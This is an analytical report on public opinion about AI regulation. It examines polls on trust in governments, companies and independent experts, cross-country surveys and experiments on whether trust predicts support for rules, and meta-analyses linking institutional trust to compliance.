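Fathom has an interest in independent experts coming first, and it described them flatteringly, as including public-interest groups. The description probably made little difference, because plain "independent organizations" scored almost as well. Independent experts also led when Navigator Research asked people to pick the three entities they most trusted to regulate AI. Forty-eight percent picked experts from outside the government and the industry, 33% a new federal agency similar to the Food and Drug Administration, and 21% AI companies, while 17% trusted nobody on the list. Since people could pick only three, those who didn't pick a new agency wouldn't necessarily distrust one.

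Fathom's 50% for technology companies is harder to reconcile with other polls. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, only 24% of Americans had a lot of trust or some trust in "the leaders of AI companies". Trust may have fallen in the year between the two surveys. People may also trust a company whose products they use more than they trust its leaders.

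People can trust a company and still not want it to judge its own products. Companies scored higher than federal agencies in Fathom's ratings. But when Verasight asked who should generally have the final say if the government and AI companies disagree over safety, 49% chose the government, 16% chose the companies, and 35% were not sure.

Verasight then asked about a real dispute between the US government and Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, over the safety of a new model. The dispute was under way during the survey, according to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026). Asked whom they trusted more to determine whether the model was safe, 30% of respondents chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic. The other 56% said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. That is understandable, since only 51% of the respondents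 in Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) had heard of Claude.

Among people who expressed a preference, about two-thirds chose the government. This is a measure of relative trust, since a person could choose the government while thinking poorly of both options.

### How the parties changed places

Between 17 and 23 February 2026, the Pew Research Center asked 5,119 US adults how much confidence they had in the government to regulate AI effectively, and in companies to develop and use it responsibly. Pew's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) compares the answers with those from 2024. The table shows the share with "not too much" confidence or none. Each party's figures include independents who lean towards it.

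| Little or no confidence | 2024 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In the government:** all adults | 62% | 67% | +5 |
| Republicans | 70% | 61% | −9 |
| Democrats | 54% | 74% | +20 |
| **In companies:** all adults | 59% | 59% | 0 |
| Republicans | 60% | 53% | −7 |
| Democrats | 59% | 65% | +6 |

In 2024, under Joe Biden, Republicans were 16 points more sceptical of the government than Democrats. By February 2026, with Donald Trump as president, Democrats were 13 points more sceptical than Republicans. Answers to a question about regulating AI evidently also reflect approval of whoever holds office.

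A rough calculation shows how large that part might be. If losing the presidency makes one party more doubtful by as much as winning it makes the other less doubtful, then to produce changes of +20 and −9, the switch of president would have moved each party by 14.5 points, and a general rise in doubt would have added 5.5 points in both. The partisan movement would then be more than twice as large as the general one, but it almost disappears from the national figure because it pushed the two parties in opposite directions.

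The two surveys can't separate people's views of Trump from their views of his AI policy, because policy changed along with the president. Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI when he took office, which gave Democrats who wanted strict rules a reason besides party loyalty to lose confidence and Republicans who preferred light regulation a reason to gain it.

Most of the doubt does not depend on which party is in power, however. A majority in each party had little or no confidence in the government even when their own party held the presidency (54% of Democrats under Biden and 61% of Republicans under Trump). A large minority of people changed their view when the president changed.

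A fall in measured trust after an election can therefore be a poor sign of lasting decline, because some of it may reverse when the presidency changes hands again. Support for an AI agency that people see as the president's would probably rise and fall in the same way. Support for independent experts might depend less on who is president. In Fathom's survey, 59% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans trusted them, compared with 40% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans for federal agencies. But trust in the experts might divide more along party lines once a president had appointed them.

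Democrats now have less confidence in the government than Republicans do, but they are more likely to want it to do more. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey conducted in the same weeks as Pew's, Democrats were 24 points more likely than Republicans to say that the government had done too little. This fits poorly with a simple version of the trust heuristic, but Democrats also tend to favour regulation of most things, and separating the effect of that preference from the effect of trust requires data on individuals.

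AI is not yet as partisan as other issues. Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democrat who lost to Trump in 2024, would have done a better or worse job than he had in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 24% said "about the same", the highest share for any area. The parties were still far apart, with 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans thinking she would have done better. That 65-point gap is large, though smaller than the gaps of 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy.

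In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 US adults on 24–28 September, 39% said that neither party could be trusted to do a good job of handling AI, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% trusted the Republicans more. The poll also found that 31% approved of how Trump was dealing with AI (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

### British fears of a government too close to the industry

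The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, surveyed 1,928 UK adults about regulation in late 2025. Parker (2025), an associate director at the institute, reports the results in *Great (public) expectations*. Of those surveyed, 89% said it was important that AI is regulated independently, and 84% were concerned that the government would put technology companies' needs before the public's when regulating AI. If all respondents answered both questions, at least 73% held both views (89 + 84 − 100).

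The pattern is stronger in another British survey, Diffusion.Au's *UK AI Compass*. YouGov surveyed 2,911 UK adults for Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights in December 2025. Of these, 85% wanted stronger government action on AI and 80% didn't trust the government to manage it, so at least 65% must have held both views.

These people may be consistent. The Americans in Hetherington's account feared that a big federal programme would make things worse, which is a reason to want less government. The fear in the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey is that ministers will be too soft on companies, which is a reason to want firmer rules and a regulator that ministers can't pressure. A survey that measures only how much people trust the government can't distinguish these two kinds of distrust.

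People might also well say they are "concerned" that the government will favour technology companies even if they think there is only a one-in-five chance of it. In the same survey, 51% said they did not trust large technology companies to act in the public interest, far fewer than were concerned about the government favouring them.

### Differences between countries

The American and British doubts are unusually strong. For its AI Monitor, the polling company Ipsos asked 23,216 adults in 30 countries between 21 March and 4 April 2025 whether they trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the average at 54%, with the lowest share in the United States.

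| Country | Trust their government to regulate AI responsibly |
|---|---|
| Singapore | 81% |
| Indonesia | 76% |
| Chile | 67% |
| India | 65% |
| Germany | 49% |
| Sweden | 46% |
| France | 42% |
| Great Britain | 39% |
| Japan | 32% |
| United States | 31% |

The ranking does not follow how much people trust strangers. Swedes are among the most trusting of strangers, yet fewer than half trust their government on AI. Support for rules is also high where trust in the regulator is low. Across the 30 countries, 79% of respondents said that products and services using AI should have to disclose it, a view Stanford HAI describes as shared in every country.

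Some of the highest figures may be unreliable. People may report more trust than they feel in a country where criticising the government can be risky. Online surveys can also over-represent younger, urban and better-educated people in emerging economies, as the AI Index warns about a different survey in the same chapter.

The American figure is uncertain too. In spring 2025, when Ipsos also ran its survey, Pew found that 44% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI "effectively" and 47% did not. Effective regulation is not necessarily responsible, but it seems unlikely that many respondents considered the difference. The rest of the gap between the surveys probably comes from differences in their samples and answer options.

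The OECD's trust survey of late 2025 asked people how likely their national government would be, if new technologies became available, to regulate them in a way that helped businesses and citizens use them responsibly. Of those surveyed, 42% thought this likely. In OECD figures for other tasks, 51% thought public institutions would be ready to protect lives in a large emergency, and 41% expected proper support in an economic crisis. Fewer were confident that their country would cut its greenhouse gas emissions (38%) or that the government balanced the interests of present and future generations (34%).

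People in rich countries are therefore no more pessimistic about regulating technology than about other difficult tasks of government. But the question is about helping people make good use of technologies that might arrive in the future, so someone could answer "likely" while doubting that the same government would ever stop a powerful company from releasing a dangerous model.

### Limits of the polls

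Many respondents know little about the matters they are judging, and more of them say they are not sure as the questions become more specific. When YouGov asked whether AI should be more or less regulated, 11% were not sure. When it asked about the federal government blocking states from passing their own AI laws, 30% were not sure, 40% were opposed and 31% were in favour. Stanford HAI reports a 2025 survey by the Civic Health and Institutions Project that asked Americans in all 50 states whether federal regulation of AI would go too far or not far enough. In that survey, 41% said not far enough, 27% said too far, and more than a third were not sure.

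Most people also have more pressing concerns than AI. In Navigator Research's October survey, 21% placed AI among the five issues the president and Congress should focus on, compared with 61% for inflation and the cost of living. The share choosing AI had tripled since the previous December, so opinions may be forming quickly. Even so, a legislator who ignored the 66% who want more regulation might lose few votes over it.

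Fathom asked about 17 possible guardrails, ranging from children's online safety to a universal basic income for people who lose their jobs to AI, and a majority supported each one. Because respondents give up nothing by agreeing to a proposal in a survey, such broad support is weak evidence of what they would give up to get any of these guardrails.

Some pollsters mention a possible drawback of oversight in their questions. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 86% of Americans said they would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". This is a weaker test of support than it seems, because 64% of adults in the AP-NORC poll thought AI was developing too quickly, and for them slower development would be a benefit. A question that mentioned higher taxes or the loss of a free chatbot would be a stronger test.

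Support for regulation looks weaker when people have to choose between it and something attractive. In a survey by Ipsos and Google, also in the AI Index, 53% of Americans thought it more important to advance science, medicine and other fields through AI, and 44% preferred to protect industries through regulation. But the question didn't mention safety, and most people would find a cure for a disease more appealing than help for an industry, so the result isn't evidence that most Americans put innovation ahead of preventing harm.

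Two British surveys show how much the wording of a question matters. The Ada Lovelace Institute asked people to rate the importance of independent regulation, and 89% considered it important. An earlier survey for the institute, in late 2024, asked who should be responsible for ensuring that AI is used safely. NatCen, a research organisation, reported that 58% chose an independent regulator. Younger adults leaned more towards oversight by companies.

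Opinion may have shifted a little in the year between the surveys, but it is unlikely to have shifted by 31 points. Few people will call independent regulation unimportant when offered no alternative, and some who call it important will prefer another body when given a choice. CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation* presented the 89% as strong support for an independent regulator with enforcement powers, which is more specific than the answer Parker describes. A more careful reading is that almost everyone in Britain likes the idea of independent oversight, and perhaps six in ten would give the job to an independent regulator.

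None of these questions named an existing AI oversight body, so respondents could picture whatever they liked. A hypothetical regulator has no record of missing dangerous models or hiring its chief from the industry. Even a slightly more concrete description seems to reduce support, since fewer of Navigator's respondents picked a new federal agency than picked independent experts. When 89% of Americans told Verasight that they wanted independent, third-party review, they had not yet heard of the outside auditors that six AI companies agreed in December 2026 to hire. Some of them may feel that an auditor paid by the company is not the kind of reviewer they wanted.

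## Tests of whether trust in government predicts support for AI regulation

Polls show that many people want AI regulated and distrust their government, but they don't show whether distrustful people want regulation more or less than trusting people do. Answering that requires comparing individuals within a survey. The largest study to do so found no clear link between trust in government and support for AI regulation. A smaller American study found that people who trust the government more are more supportive of regulation, but only after adjusting for their views of AI and the companies that make it.

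### A survey experiment in seven countries

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US in December 2025. Participants first said how far they agreed that "AI requires regulation", on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The average was 5.3.

The survey then included a conjoint experiment, in which participants chose between proposals with randomly assigned features. The proposals varied in whether they would strengthen people's safety or technological innovation, whether government authorities or technology firms would develop them, and whether they would apply nationally or internationally. Participants compared nine pairs of proposals, three each for AI in the workplace, policing and warfare.

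One pair of proposals might set a national government scheme for safety against an international scheme in which technology firms promote innovation. Someone who picks the first might care about safety, want the government in charge or prefer national rules, and one choice doesn't show which. But the features are combined at random, so across 128,000 choices safety appears equally often with each of the other features. If people pick safety proposals more often, safety must be the reason.

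People picked a proposal 12 percentage points more often when it aimed at safety than when it aimed at innovation. They favoured government over technology firms, and international over national rules, by about three points each. These gaps are averages that include pairs in which both proposals had the same feature. When only one proposal aimed at safety, people chose it about 61% of the time. They chose government, or international rules, a little under 53% of the time when the proposals differed on those features. These percentages are calculated from the published figures.

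The last two preferences are slight. Participants picked whichever proposal came first on the page 56% of the time, so the layout influenced them more than the choice between government and technology firms did. The layout doesn't bias the results, because every feature appeared equally often in both positions, but its effect suggests that many people don't hold these opinions very firmly.

The averages also hide large differences between countries. In the table, positive numbers are preferences for the first option in each heading, in percentage points. Asterisks mark estimates that could easily be due to chance.

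| Country | Agreement that AI requires regulation (1–7) | Safety over innovation | Government over technology firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.6 | 1* | 10 | −4 |
| UK | 5.5 | 22 | 5 | 3 |
| US | 5.4 | 17 | 3 | 0* |
| Germany | 5.3 | 21 | 6 | 4 |
| Brazil | 5.3 | 9 | −3 | 5 |
| South Africa | 5.1 | 14 | −3* | 7 |
| India | 4.8 | 3* | 2* | 5 |

Brazilians slightly preferred rules developed by technology firms. Lundgren and Tallberg connect this with earlier research finding that people favour alternatives to the state where the state is less well equipped for a complex task. This kind of distrust seems to affect who people want to write the rules rather than whether they want rules, since Brazilians agreed about as strongly as Germans that AI requires regulation.

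People in five of the seven countries preferred international rules, which is some evidence against the claim that the public resists distant regulation. The exceptions were the two leading AI powers, China, where participants preferred national rules, and the United States, where they had no clear preference. The preference for international rules was strongest for military AI, where one country's restraint achieves little if its rivals don't share it. It was essentially absent among people who opposed giving up some national sovereignty to solve global problems.

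But "international" here meant rules agreed by many countries, which are easier to like than a foreign official who can fine a local company. The survey also asked how much people trusted others and whether they felt more like citizens of their country or of the world. Researchers could use those answers to test directly whether people with narrow trust reject international rules, but Lundgren and Tallberg's published breakdowns don't include them.

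### How much the null result rules out

Lundgren and Tallberg compared people with high and low trust in their national government who lived in the same country and were similar in age, education, income, occupation, ideology, knowledge of AI, perception of its risks and trust in technology firms. Those with high trust in government scored 0.12 points higher on the seven-point regulation question. The plausible range is about −0.03 to 0.28, so the true difference could be zero.

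The effect of trust could also be slightly positive, but the survey is large enough to rule out a large positive effect. People who saw AI mainly as a risk scored 0.63 points higher than those who saw it mainly as an opportunity, and highly educated people scored 0.66 points higher than those with little education. Even the upper end of the estimated range for trust's effect is less than half of either difference.

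Some features of the survey could have hidden a link. About 39% of participants failed a demanding attention check, which told them to ignore a question about their news sources and tick only "Radio" and "TikTok". Careless answers make any real relationship look weaker. The analysis also averages across seven countries, so a positive link in one could offset a negative link in another. Lundgren and Tallberg had not planned this analysis in advance, unlike their main experiment, so it's better treated as a first look than a decisive test.

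The wording of the question matters more because it mentions no agency, cost or penalty. Someone who distrusts the government could agree while imagining rules that companies write for themselves. The trust heuristic applies mainly when people have to give something up, so answers to this question are unlikely to show its effect.

When participants had to choose who would make the rules, those with more trust in their government had a stronger preference for government over technology firms. Those who trusted the United Nations more were slightly more in favour of international rules. People who trusted technology companies had a weaker preference for government, though they still leaned towards it. These comparisons were exploratory too, but they suggest that a government agency could lose support when trust falls, even if people want rules as much as before.

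### Effects that could cancel out

A link of about zero can also arise when distrust has two opposite effects. People who distrust institutions may support regulation more because they expect companies to behave badly and nobody to stop them, but they may also support it less because they have less confidence that officials would enforce the rules fairly.

Here is an invented example in which support is simply the sum of the two.

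| Invented figures | Trusting person | Distrustful person | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt need for rules | 3.0 | 3.2 | +0.2 |
| Confidence in the rules | 2.5 | 2.3 | −0.2 |
| Support for regulation | 5.5 | 5.5 | 0 |

A survey of people like these would find no link between trust and support, although distrust affects both their confidence in the rules and their view of AI companies. If a scandal then showed that the regulator had ignored a dangerous fault, it might lower confidence in the rules by 0.2 without making AI companies seem any worse. Support would then fall, even though the survey had found no link between support and trust.

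In the same example, if researchers compare only people who feel an equal need for rules, the first effect disappears and distrustful people appear 0.2 points less supportive. Lundgren and Tallberg come close to this comparison by holding constant how risky people think AI is and how much they trust technology firms. If large opposite effects had been cancelling out, the second should have appeared in their analysis as a clear positive link between trust and support. They found a link of 0.12 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

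Their published correlations allow a rough check. Trust in government has a correlation of 0.06 with support for regulation and −0.26 with seeing AI as a risk, which in turn has a correlation of 0.11 with support. Among people who see AI as equally risky, each standard deviation of trust should then go with

(0.06 + 0.26 × 0.11) / (1 − 0.26²) ≈ 0.10

standard deviations more support. Trusting people see less risk in AI, however, and that takes away about 0.04, which leaves the original 0.06. The two effects do run in opposite directions, but both are small.

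This calculation ignores differences between the seven countries. Perceived risk is also an imperfect measure of how much people feel a need for rules, since someone can see AI as a great opportunity and want it regulated for that reason. The calculation may therefore miss some cancelling, but this survey gives little reason to think there is much.

### An American study that finds a link

The best evidence that trust predicts support for AI regulation comes from the United States. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a survey of 1,099 American adults conducted from May to July 2023. The survey measured support for slowing AI development, through public campaigns or government regulation, and for outright bans on certain advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence smarter than humans, and on the data centres that could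 train it.

Each additional standard deviation of trust in government was associated with 0.23 standard deviations more support for slowing AI and 0.20 more for bans. These estimates control for trust in AI companies and in AI technology, demographic traits, and political views. People who had more trust in AI companies or in AI technology were less supportive of both policies. When the analysis also controlled for how dangerous people thought AI was, the estimates for trust in government fell to 0.16 and 0.12 but remained statistically significant.

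However, only one of the three questions in the measure asked how far people trusted governments. The other two asked whether governments had the power to regulate AI. Someone who thinks no government can control AI will see little point in a law to slow it down, even if she thinks officials are honest. When Bullock and colleagues used the trust question alone, both effects fell to 0.09 and were barely statistically significant. This suggests that believing regulation is possible matters more than trusting whoever would do it.

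Before adjustment, the correlations have the opposite sign. People who trusted governments more were less likely to support slowing AI (−0.28) or banning it (−0.20), because they also tended to trust AI companies (0.68) and AI technology (0.62) and so saw less reason to slow AI down. Among people with the same trust in AI companies and technology, the adjusted figures predict slightly less support for a slowdown from those who distrust the government. These are the opposing effects described in the cancelling argument, and here the effect of trust in AI is large enough to reverse the sign of the correlation.

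If people lose trust in government alone, perhaps after a corruption scandal, the adjusted figures are the better guide, and they imply a small drop in support for strict rules. The simple correlations are more useful if people lose trust in governments, companies and technology together, and they imply that support would rise. The worry about AI-made falsehoods is mostly about a general loss of trust, which is closer to the second case. Both predictions assume that people whose trust falls would come to view regulation as people with less trust already do, and a single survey can't show that.

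The findings of Bullock and colleagues and those of Lundgren and Tallberg differ less than they first appear to. People with high and low trust in the seven-country survey were probably about two standard deviations apart. If so, each standard deviation of trust was associated with roughly 0.04 standard deviations more support, compared with 0.09 in the American survey. Both associations are positive but small, and trust may have mattered more in the American survey because it asked about stricter policies.

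The results of an American survey could also depend on when it was done. Democrats support AI regulation more than Republicans do, and each party's supporters trust the government more when their party holds the White House. That alone would produce a positive link between trust and support under Biden, as in 2023, and a negative one under Trump. Bullock and colleagues adjusted for how liberal or conservative people were, and they asked about "governments" in general, so partisanship probably explains only part of their result. Even so, an American estimate from 2023 may not hold in 2026.

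Both studies compare different people at one point in time. The earlier experiments on welfare spending suggest that changing people's trust may barely change the policies they want, and none of the studies discussed here tested this experimentally for AI regulation.

### Party, news and the adequacy of existing rules

*Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) studies why some people want AI regulated and others don't. It uses a telephone survey of 1,506 people in Germany, which the federal government's press office commissioned in June 2023. About 90% of respondents thought there should be legal requirements for AI.

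Cremaschi and colleagues used a Bayesian network, a map of which answers depend directly on which others. Suppose that people interested in AI are more likely to have heard of the EU's rules, and that those who have heard of them are more likely to want legal requirements. An ordinary comparison would show that interest is correlated with support. A Bayesian network can show that interest matters only through awareness, with one arrow from interest to awareness and another from awareness to support. An algorithm searches for the arrows that best fit the data without making the network needlessly complicated. The researchers repeated the search on 2,000 random resamples of the survey to see which arrows were reliable. They also ruled out some directions in advance, so that opinions about AI could not, for example, determine someone's age.

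The model had direct paths to support for legal requirements from three variables: people's view of the planned EU rules, their voting intention and whether they had recently come across AI in the media.

| Group of respondents | Want legal requirements for AI |
|---|---|
| Think the EU rules are not strict enough | 93% |
| Think the EU rules are appropriate | 92% |
| Think the EU rules are too strict | 73% |
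| Intend to vote for a party on the left | 94% |
| Intend to vote for a party on the right | 88% |
| Other, including non-voters | 84% |
| Recently saw or heard about AI in the media | 92% |
| Did not | 82% |

Cremaschi and colleagues report that views of the EU rules explain 32.9% of the variance in support, voting intention 13.4% and media exposure 12.3%. But applying their formula to the percentages in the table gives only about 4.5% of the total variance for views of the EU rules and under 2% for media exposure. The reported figures for these two factors are about seven times higher, so they are probably shares of the much smaller part of the variance that the network can explain. Most of the difference between supporters and opponents remains unexplained, partly because there are so few opponents.

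The survey had no question about trust in government, so the network can't show whether trust matters. The closest proxy is the group of non-voters and others, which may well include many people disillusioned with politics. Support in this group was ten points lower than among left-wing voters, but five in six still wanted legal requirements. A better clue is that people who thought the rules too lax were as supportive as those who thought them about right. Dissatisfaction with what the authorities are doing doesn't seem to put people off regulation unless they think the authorities are doing too much.

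### Trust and opinions of AI itself

Several studies measure what people think of AI or of the government's use of it, rather than whether they support regulating it. These opinions are not evidence of support for regulation, because someone who expects AI to cure diseases may still want it strictly regulated, and someone who thinks it is overrated may not care.

Flanders and Nungsari (2026), in *Conditional Values*, used provisional data from the latest round of the World Values Survey, covering 40,960 people in 24 countries and territories. Among those with a definite opinion, 57% thought AI was good for humanity. Flanders and Nungsari trained a machine-learning model to predict each person's opinion from their answers to several hundred other questions. Given one person with a favourable view and one with an unfavourable one, the model correctly identified which was which about 77% of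 the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The best predictor of people's views of AI was whether they thought that science and technology make the world better. It was the only question that ranked among the ten most useful in every country at least some of the time. Trust was less useful, and its link to views of AI depended on whom people trusted. Trust in other people and confidence in social media went with favourable views. But after accounting for the other factors in the model, having more confidence in government than is usual in one's country could go with an unfavourable view. Broader confidence that institutions are honest and competent went with favourable views in some groups of people and had no clear link in others.

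Trust also had little influence in an older American survey, from June 2018. Respondents said how much they trusted various bodies to develop and manage AI, but according to *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), none of their answers predicted whether they supported developing it. This was a surprise, because earlier studies of genetically modified food and nanotechnology had found that people who trusted the responsible institutions were more supportive of the technology. The survey took place four years before ChatGPT's release, so many respondents may have had no settled view of AI for their trust to influence.

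Trust matters more when the question is about the government's own AI. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a 2023 Belgian experiment in which people read about the ethical safeguards on government AI projects. The information did little to change their trust or their support for the projects. Their existing attitudes, including trust in government, were better predictors.

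The largest study of this kind is the OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026), based on the organisation's 2025 trust survey. Respondents rated their confidence that government agencies using AI would meet each of six goals, such as cutting costs, protecting personal data and treating everyone fairly. On average across member countries, 35% were not confident about any of the six. People who trusted their national government were more hopeful than those who did not.

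The OECD found that people who thought their government would regulate new technologies appropriately were confident of 0.75 more of the six outcomes, on average, than otherwise similar people who did not. This difference was larger than those for trust in the national government or the civil service, which fits the American finding that belief in a government's ability to regulate matters more than general trust. Part of the association may reflect optimism, since both questions ask people to predict how well the government will handle technology.

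People who trust government do not necessarily want stricter oversight of AI. Someone who expects government agencies to use AI fairly may see less need for anyone to inspect them. High trust could therefore increase support for an agency that supervises private companies but reduce support for one that supervises the state.

### Why countries and individuals can differ

The OECD found that people who trusted government more were also more hopeful about its use of AI, but hope was no higher in countries where trust was higher. In Norway and Iceland, where trust in government is comparatively high, over 40% of people had no confidence in any of the six outcomes surveyed. These findings are compatible because one compares individuals and the other compares countries.

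| Invented figures | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Share who trust the government | 70% | 30% |
| Hopeful about government AI, among those who trust it | 45% | 60% |
| Hopeful about government AI, among everyone else | 25% | 40% |
| Hopeful about government AI, whole country | 39% | 46% |

In both countries, people who trust the government are 20 points more likely to be hopeful. Yet the country with more trust has less hope, because both trusting and distrusting people in Country A are 15 points less likely to be hopeful than their counterparts in Country B. Many things could cause that difference. Country A might already have good public services, which people think software is more likely to spoil than improve. In Country B, where people queue all morning for a permit and may have to bribe the clerk, software could look like an improvement.

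In *Uneven Use, Similar Trust?*, Lucau, George-Voicu and Christensen (2026) compare Denmark and Romania and warn against inferring how individuals behave from national averages, an error known as the ecological fallacy. In spring 2026, 67% of Danes and 25% of Romanians tended to trust their national parliament. In an earlier international survey, Romanians trusted AI slightly more than Danes did, at 4.1 against 3.8 on a seven-point scale. The Romanian sample contained too many university graduates, so that small lead may not be real, but the large gap in trust in parliament clearly doesn't extend to trust in AI. The comparison can't show whether a Dane who trusts parliament is more or less likely than other Danes to trust AI.

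Flanders and Nungsari found an even sharper contrast for faith in science. Across most of their sample, people who thought science improves the world were more likely to think AI was good for humanity. But the group of countries with the least faith in science (Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco) had the most favourable views of AI, with 66% of those who had an opinion viewing it favourably. Many people in those countries had no opinion or had never heard of AI, so the 66% figure may reflect the views of an unusually well-informed minority.

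Comparing countries can also mislead about whether distrust increases support for AI regulation. In the 2025 Ipsos survey, Indians were about twice as likely as Americans to trust their government to regulate AI responsibly. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, Americans agreed more strongly than Indians that AI requires regulation. This pattern fits the model in *Regulation and Distrust*, which predicts that distrust creates demand for rules. But Lundgren and Tallberg found that within countries, distrustful people were no keener on regulation than trusting people, so something else must account for most of the difference between India and the United States. It may be economic development, which they suggest as a reason why Indians care less than most about putting safety ahead of innovation.

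## Evidence on trust and compliance with rules

The fourth claim in the chain is that rule-breaking rises when a regulator loses public backing. The weak link between trust and support for AI regulation doesn't settle this claim, because people can want a rule and still break it. The closest evidence comes from research on taxes, welfare benefits, fares and especially the COVID-19 pandemic, when governments asked whole populations to follow new rules at short notice. In these studies, people who trust public institutions comply somewhat more. But the studies are about ordinary citizens, and AI oversight bodies mostly deal with companies.

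### How strong the link is

The usual explanation again relies on the trust heuristic. A plumber who declares all his cash jobs gives up money now in the hope of decent roads and schools later. If he thinks ministers will waste the money, or that other plumbers declare nothing, he has less reason to be honest.

The broadest meta-analysis on the consequences of institutional trust combined 329 estimates from 61 papers published between 1995 and 2022, with about 3.6 million observations. The table gives the average correlations, where 0 means no link and 1 means a perfect link.

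| Outcome | Correlation with institutional trust | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-related behaviour and attitudes | 0.13 | 0.03 to 0.23 |
| Environmental policy preferences | 0.09 | 0.03 to 0.15 |
| Immigration policy preferences | 0.09 | 0.04 to 0.14 |
| Turning out to vote | 0.06 | 0.01 to 0.11 |
| Voting for challenger parties | −0.05 | −0.06 to −0.03 |

The paper misprints the environmental figure as 0.9 in one passage, which would mean that trust predicts people's views on the environment almost perfectly.

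The average link across all outcomes was 0.08, ignoring whether each link was positive or negative. Such an average would be above zero even if trust had no effect, because chance errors in both directions count as positive. But with a typical sample of about 2,500 people, chance alone would produce an average of only about 0.02. The links are small, but most of what the studies measured is probably real.

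Because there was so much research on the pandemic, the meta-analysis grouped compliance and attitudes to the disease together under COVID and did not report compliance separately. The figure of 0.13 is therefore only a rough guide to how closely trust is related to obeying rules.

### What a correlation of 0.13 means in people

Suppose that half the population follows a rule and half trusts public institutions. A correlation of 0.13 then means that about 56.5% of the trusting half comply, compared with 43.5% of the rest. If the trusting share falls from 50% to 40%, overall compliance becomes

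0.4 × 56.5% + 0.6 × 43.5% = 48.7%

A ten-point fall in trust would lower compliance by 1.3 points, with a plausible range of 0.3 to 2.3 points. Even a 22-point fall, as large as Japan's recent rise in trust, would lower compliance by only about three points.

This calculation assumes that trust causes the difference in behaviour, and that people who lose trust start to act like those who already lacked it. It also treats trust and compliance as yes-or-no matters, while many surveys measure them on scales. If two such scales have a correlation of 0.13 and each is split at its midpoint, the gap is smaller, with compliance of about 54% among people with higher trust and 46% among those with lower trust. The ten-point fall in trust would then lower compliance by about 0.8 points.

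A drop of 1.3 percentage points matters more when a rule covers many people. In a vaccination campaign for 50 million adults, it would mean 650,000 fewer people vaccinated. For a rule that applies to 20 AI companies, it would be about a quarter of one company, so such an average is little use for predicting what those companies will do.

### Trust in the agency or in the government

People may distrust the government and still trust one of its agencies, and the pandemic let researchers study which kind of trust mattered. *Political trust in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic* (Devine, Valgarðsson and colleagues, 2023) combined 426 estimates from 67 studies with nearly 1.5 million observations. Overall, institutional trust correlated at 0.11 with following health rules and at 0.10 with being vaccinated or willing to be. The results changed when the researchers separated trust in the government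 from trust in public health authorities, such as a health department.

| Trust in | Correlation with vaccination | Correlation with following health rules |
|---|---|---|
| Public health authorities | 0.18 | 0.06 (could be due to chance) |
| The government | 0.07 | 0.12 |

This pattern makes some sense. People deciding whether to have a new vaccine need experts to tell them whether it is safe. Staying at home for weeks is a sacrifice, and people may be readier to make it for a government they think is sharing the burden fairly. If AI is similar, trust in a specialised agency should matter most when it gives technical advice, such as a warning that a chatbot gives dangerous medical answers. Trust in the government would matter more for restrictions that people find inconvenient.

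The broader meta-analysis found no meaningful difference between trust in different institutions, but it averaged across all outcomes. Averaging the two columns here would also hide most of the difference, giving 0.12 for health authorities and about 0.10 for the government.

The link between trust and compliance also varied by region. The correlation was 0.34 in North America, 0.15 in Europe and close to zero in the other regions studied, which did not include Africa. Devine and colleagues can't explain the differences, but suggest that they may reflect culture, how political the health rules became, or a shortage of studies in some places.

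Trust in President Trump had the opposite effect from trust in most other American institutions. People who trusted him were less likely to comply with rules or get vaccinated and more likely to believe conspiracy theories. Trust makes people more likely to follow someone, so its effect depends on what that person encourages them to do. If a president said that the dangers of AI were exaggerated, the people who trusted him most might be the most likely to ignore an agency that warned about them.

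### Whether trust causes compliance

In the broader meta-analysis, 77% of the data came from studies that compared people at one point in time, 17% from studies that followed people over time, and only 6% from experiments. A correlation in data like these can arise without trust changing anyone's behaviour.

Compliance might instead raise trust. People who have spent six weeks indoors on the government's instructions have a motive to believe it knows what it is doing, since otherwise they stayed in for nothing. Fear could also raise both trust and compliance. Devine and colleagues describe research showing that trust in governments surged when the pandemic began, perhaps because of lockdowns or rising deaths. Frightened people may have rallied to their leaders and stayed at home, whatever they had thought of those leaders before.

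They still think trust more plausibly caused compliance and vaccination than the reverse, and they would be surprised if other factors explained the whole link. They may be right about the pandemic, but in the experiments on welfare spending, changing people's trust barely changed their views, which is a reason for caution.

The broader meta-analysis offers some evidence that the link is causal. The average link was 0.073 in panel studies and experiments combined, almost the same as the 0.077 in ordinary surveys. But these averages cover every outcome from voting to immigration, and panel studies, which follow people over time, can't entirely rule out other causes. The estimated links also tended to be smaller in studies that adjusted for more factors, as one would expect if some of those factors explained part of the link.

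Almost all the pandemic data were also self-reported. People who trust the government may be more reluctant to admit breaking its rules, which would make them look more compliant than they are. For all these reasons, 1.3 points is better read as a plausible upper figure for the average effect than as a forecast.

### When trust makes people less careful

Devine and colleagues cite research by Wong and Jensen, among others, suggesting that people who trusted the authorities could see COVID as less of a threat and so have less reason to take precautions. On average across the 67 studies, trust was almost unrelated to how risky or serious people thought the disease was. Individual results went in both directions, which could mean that trust alarmed some people and reassured others, or that it had no effect and the results varied by chance.

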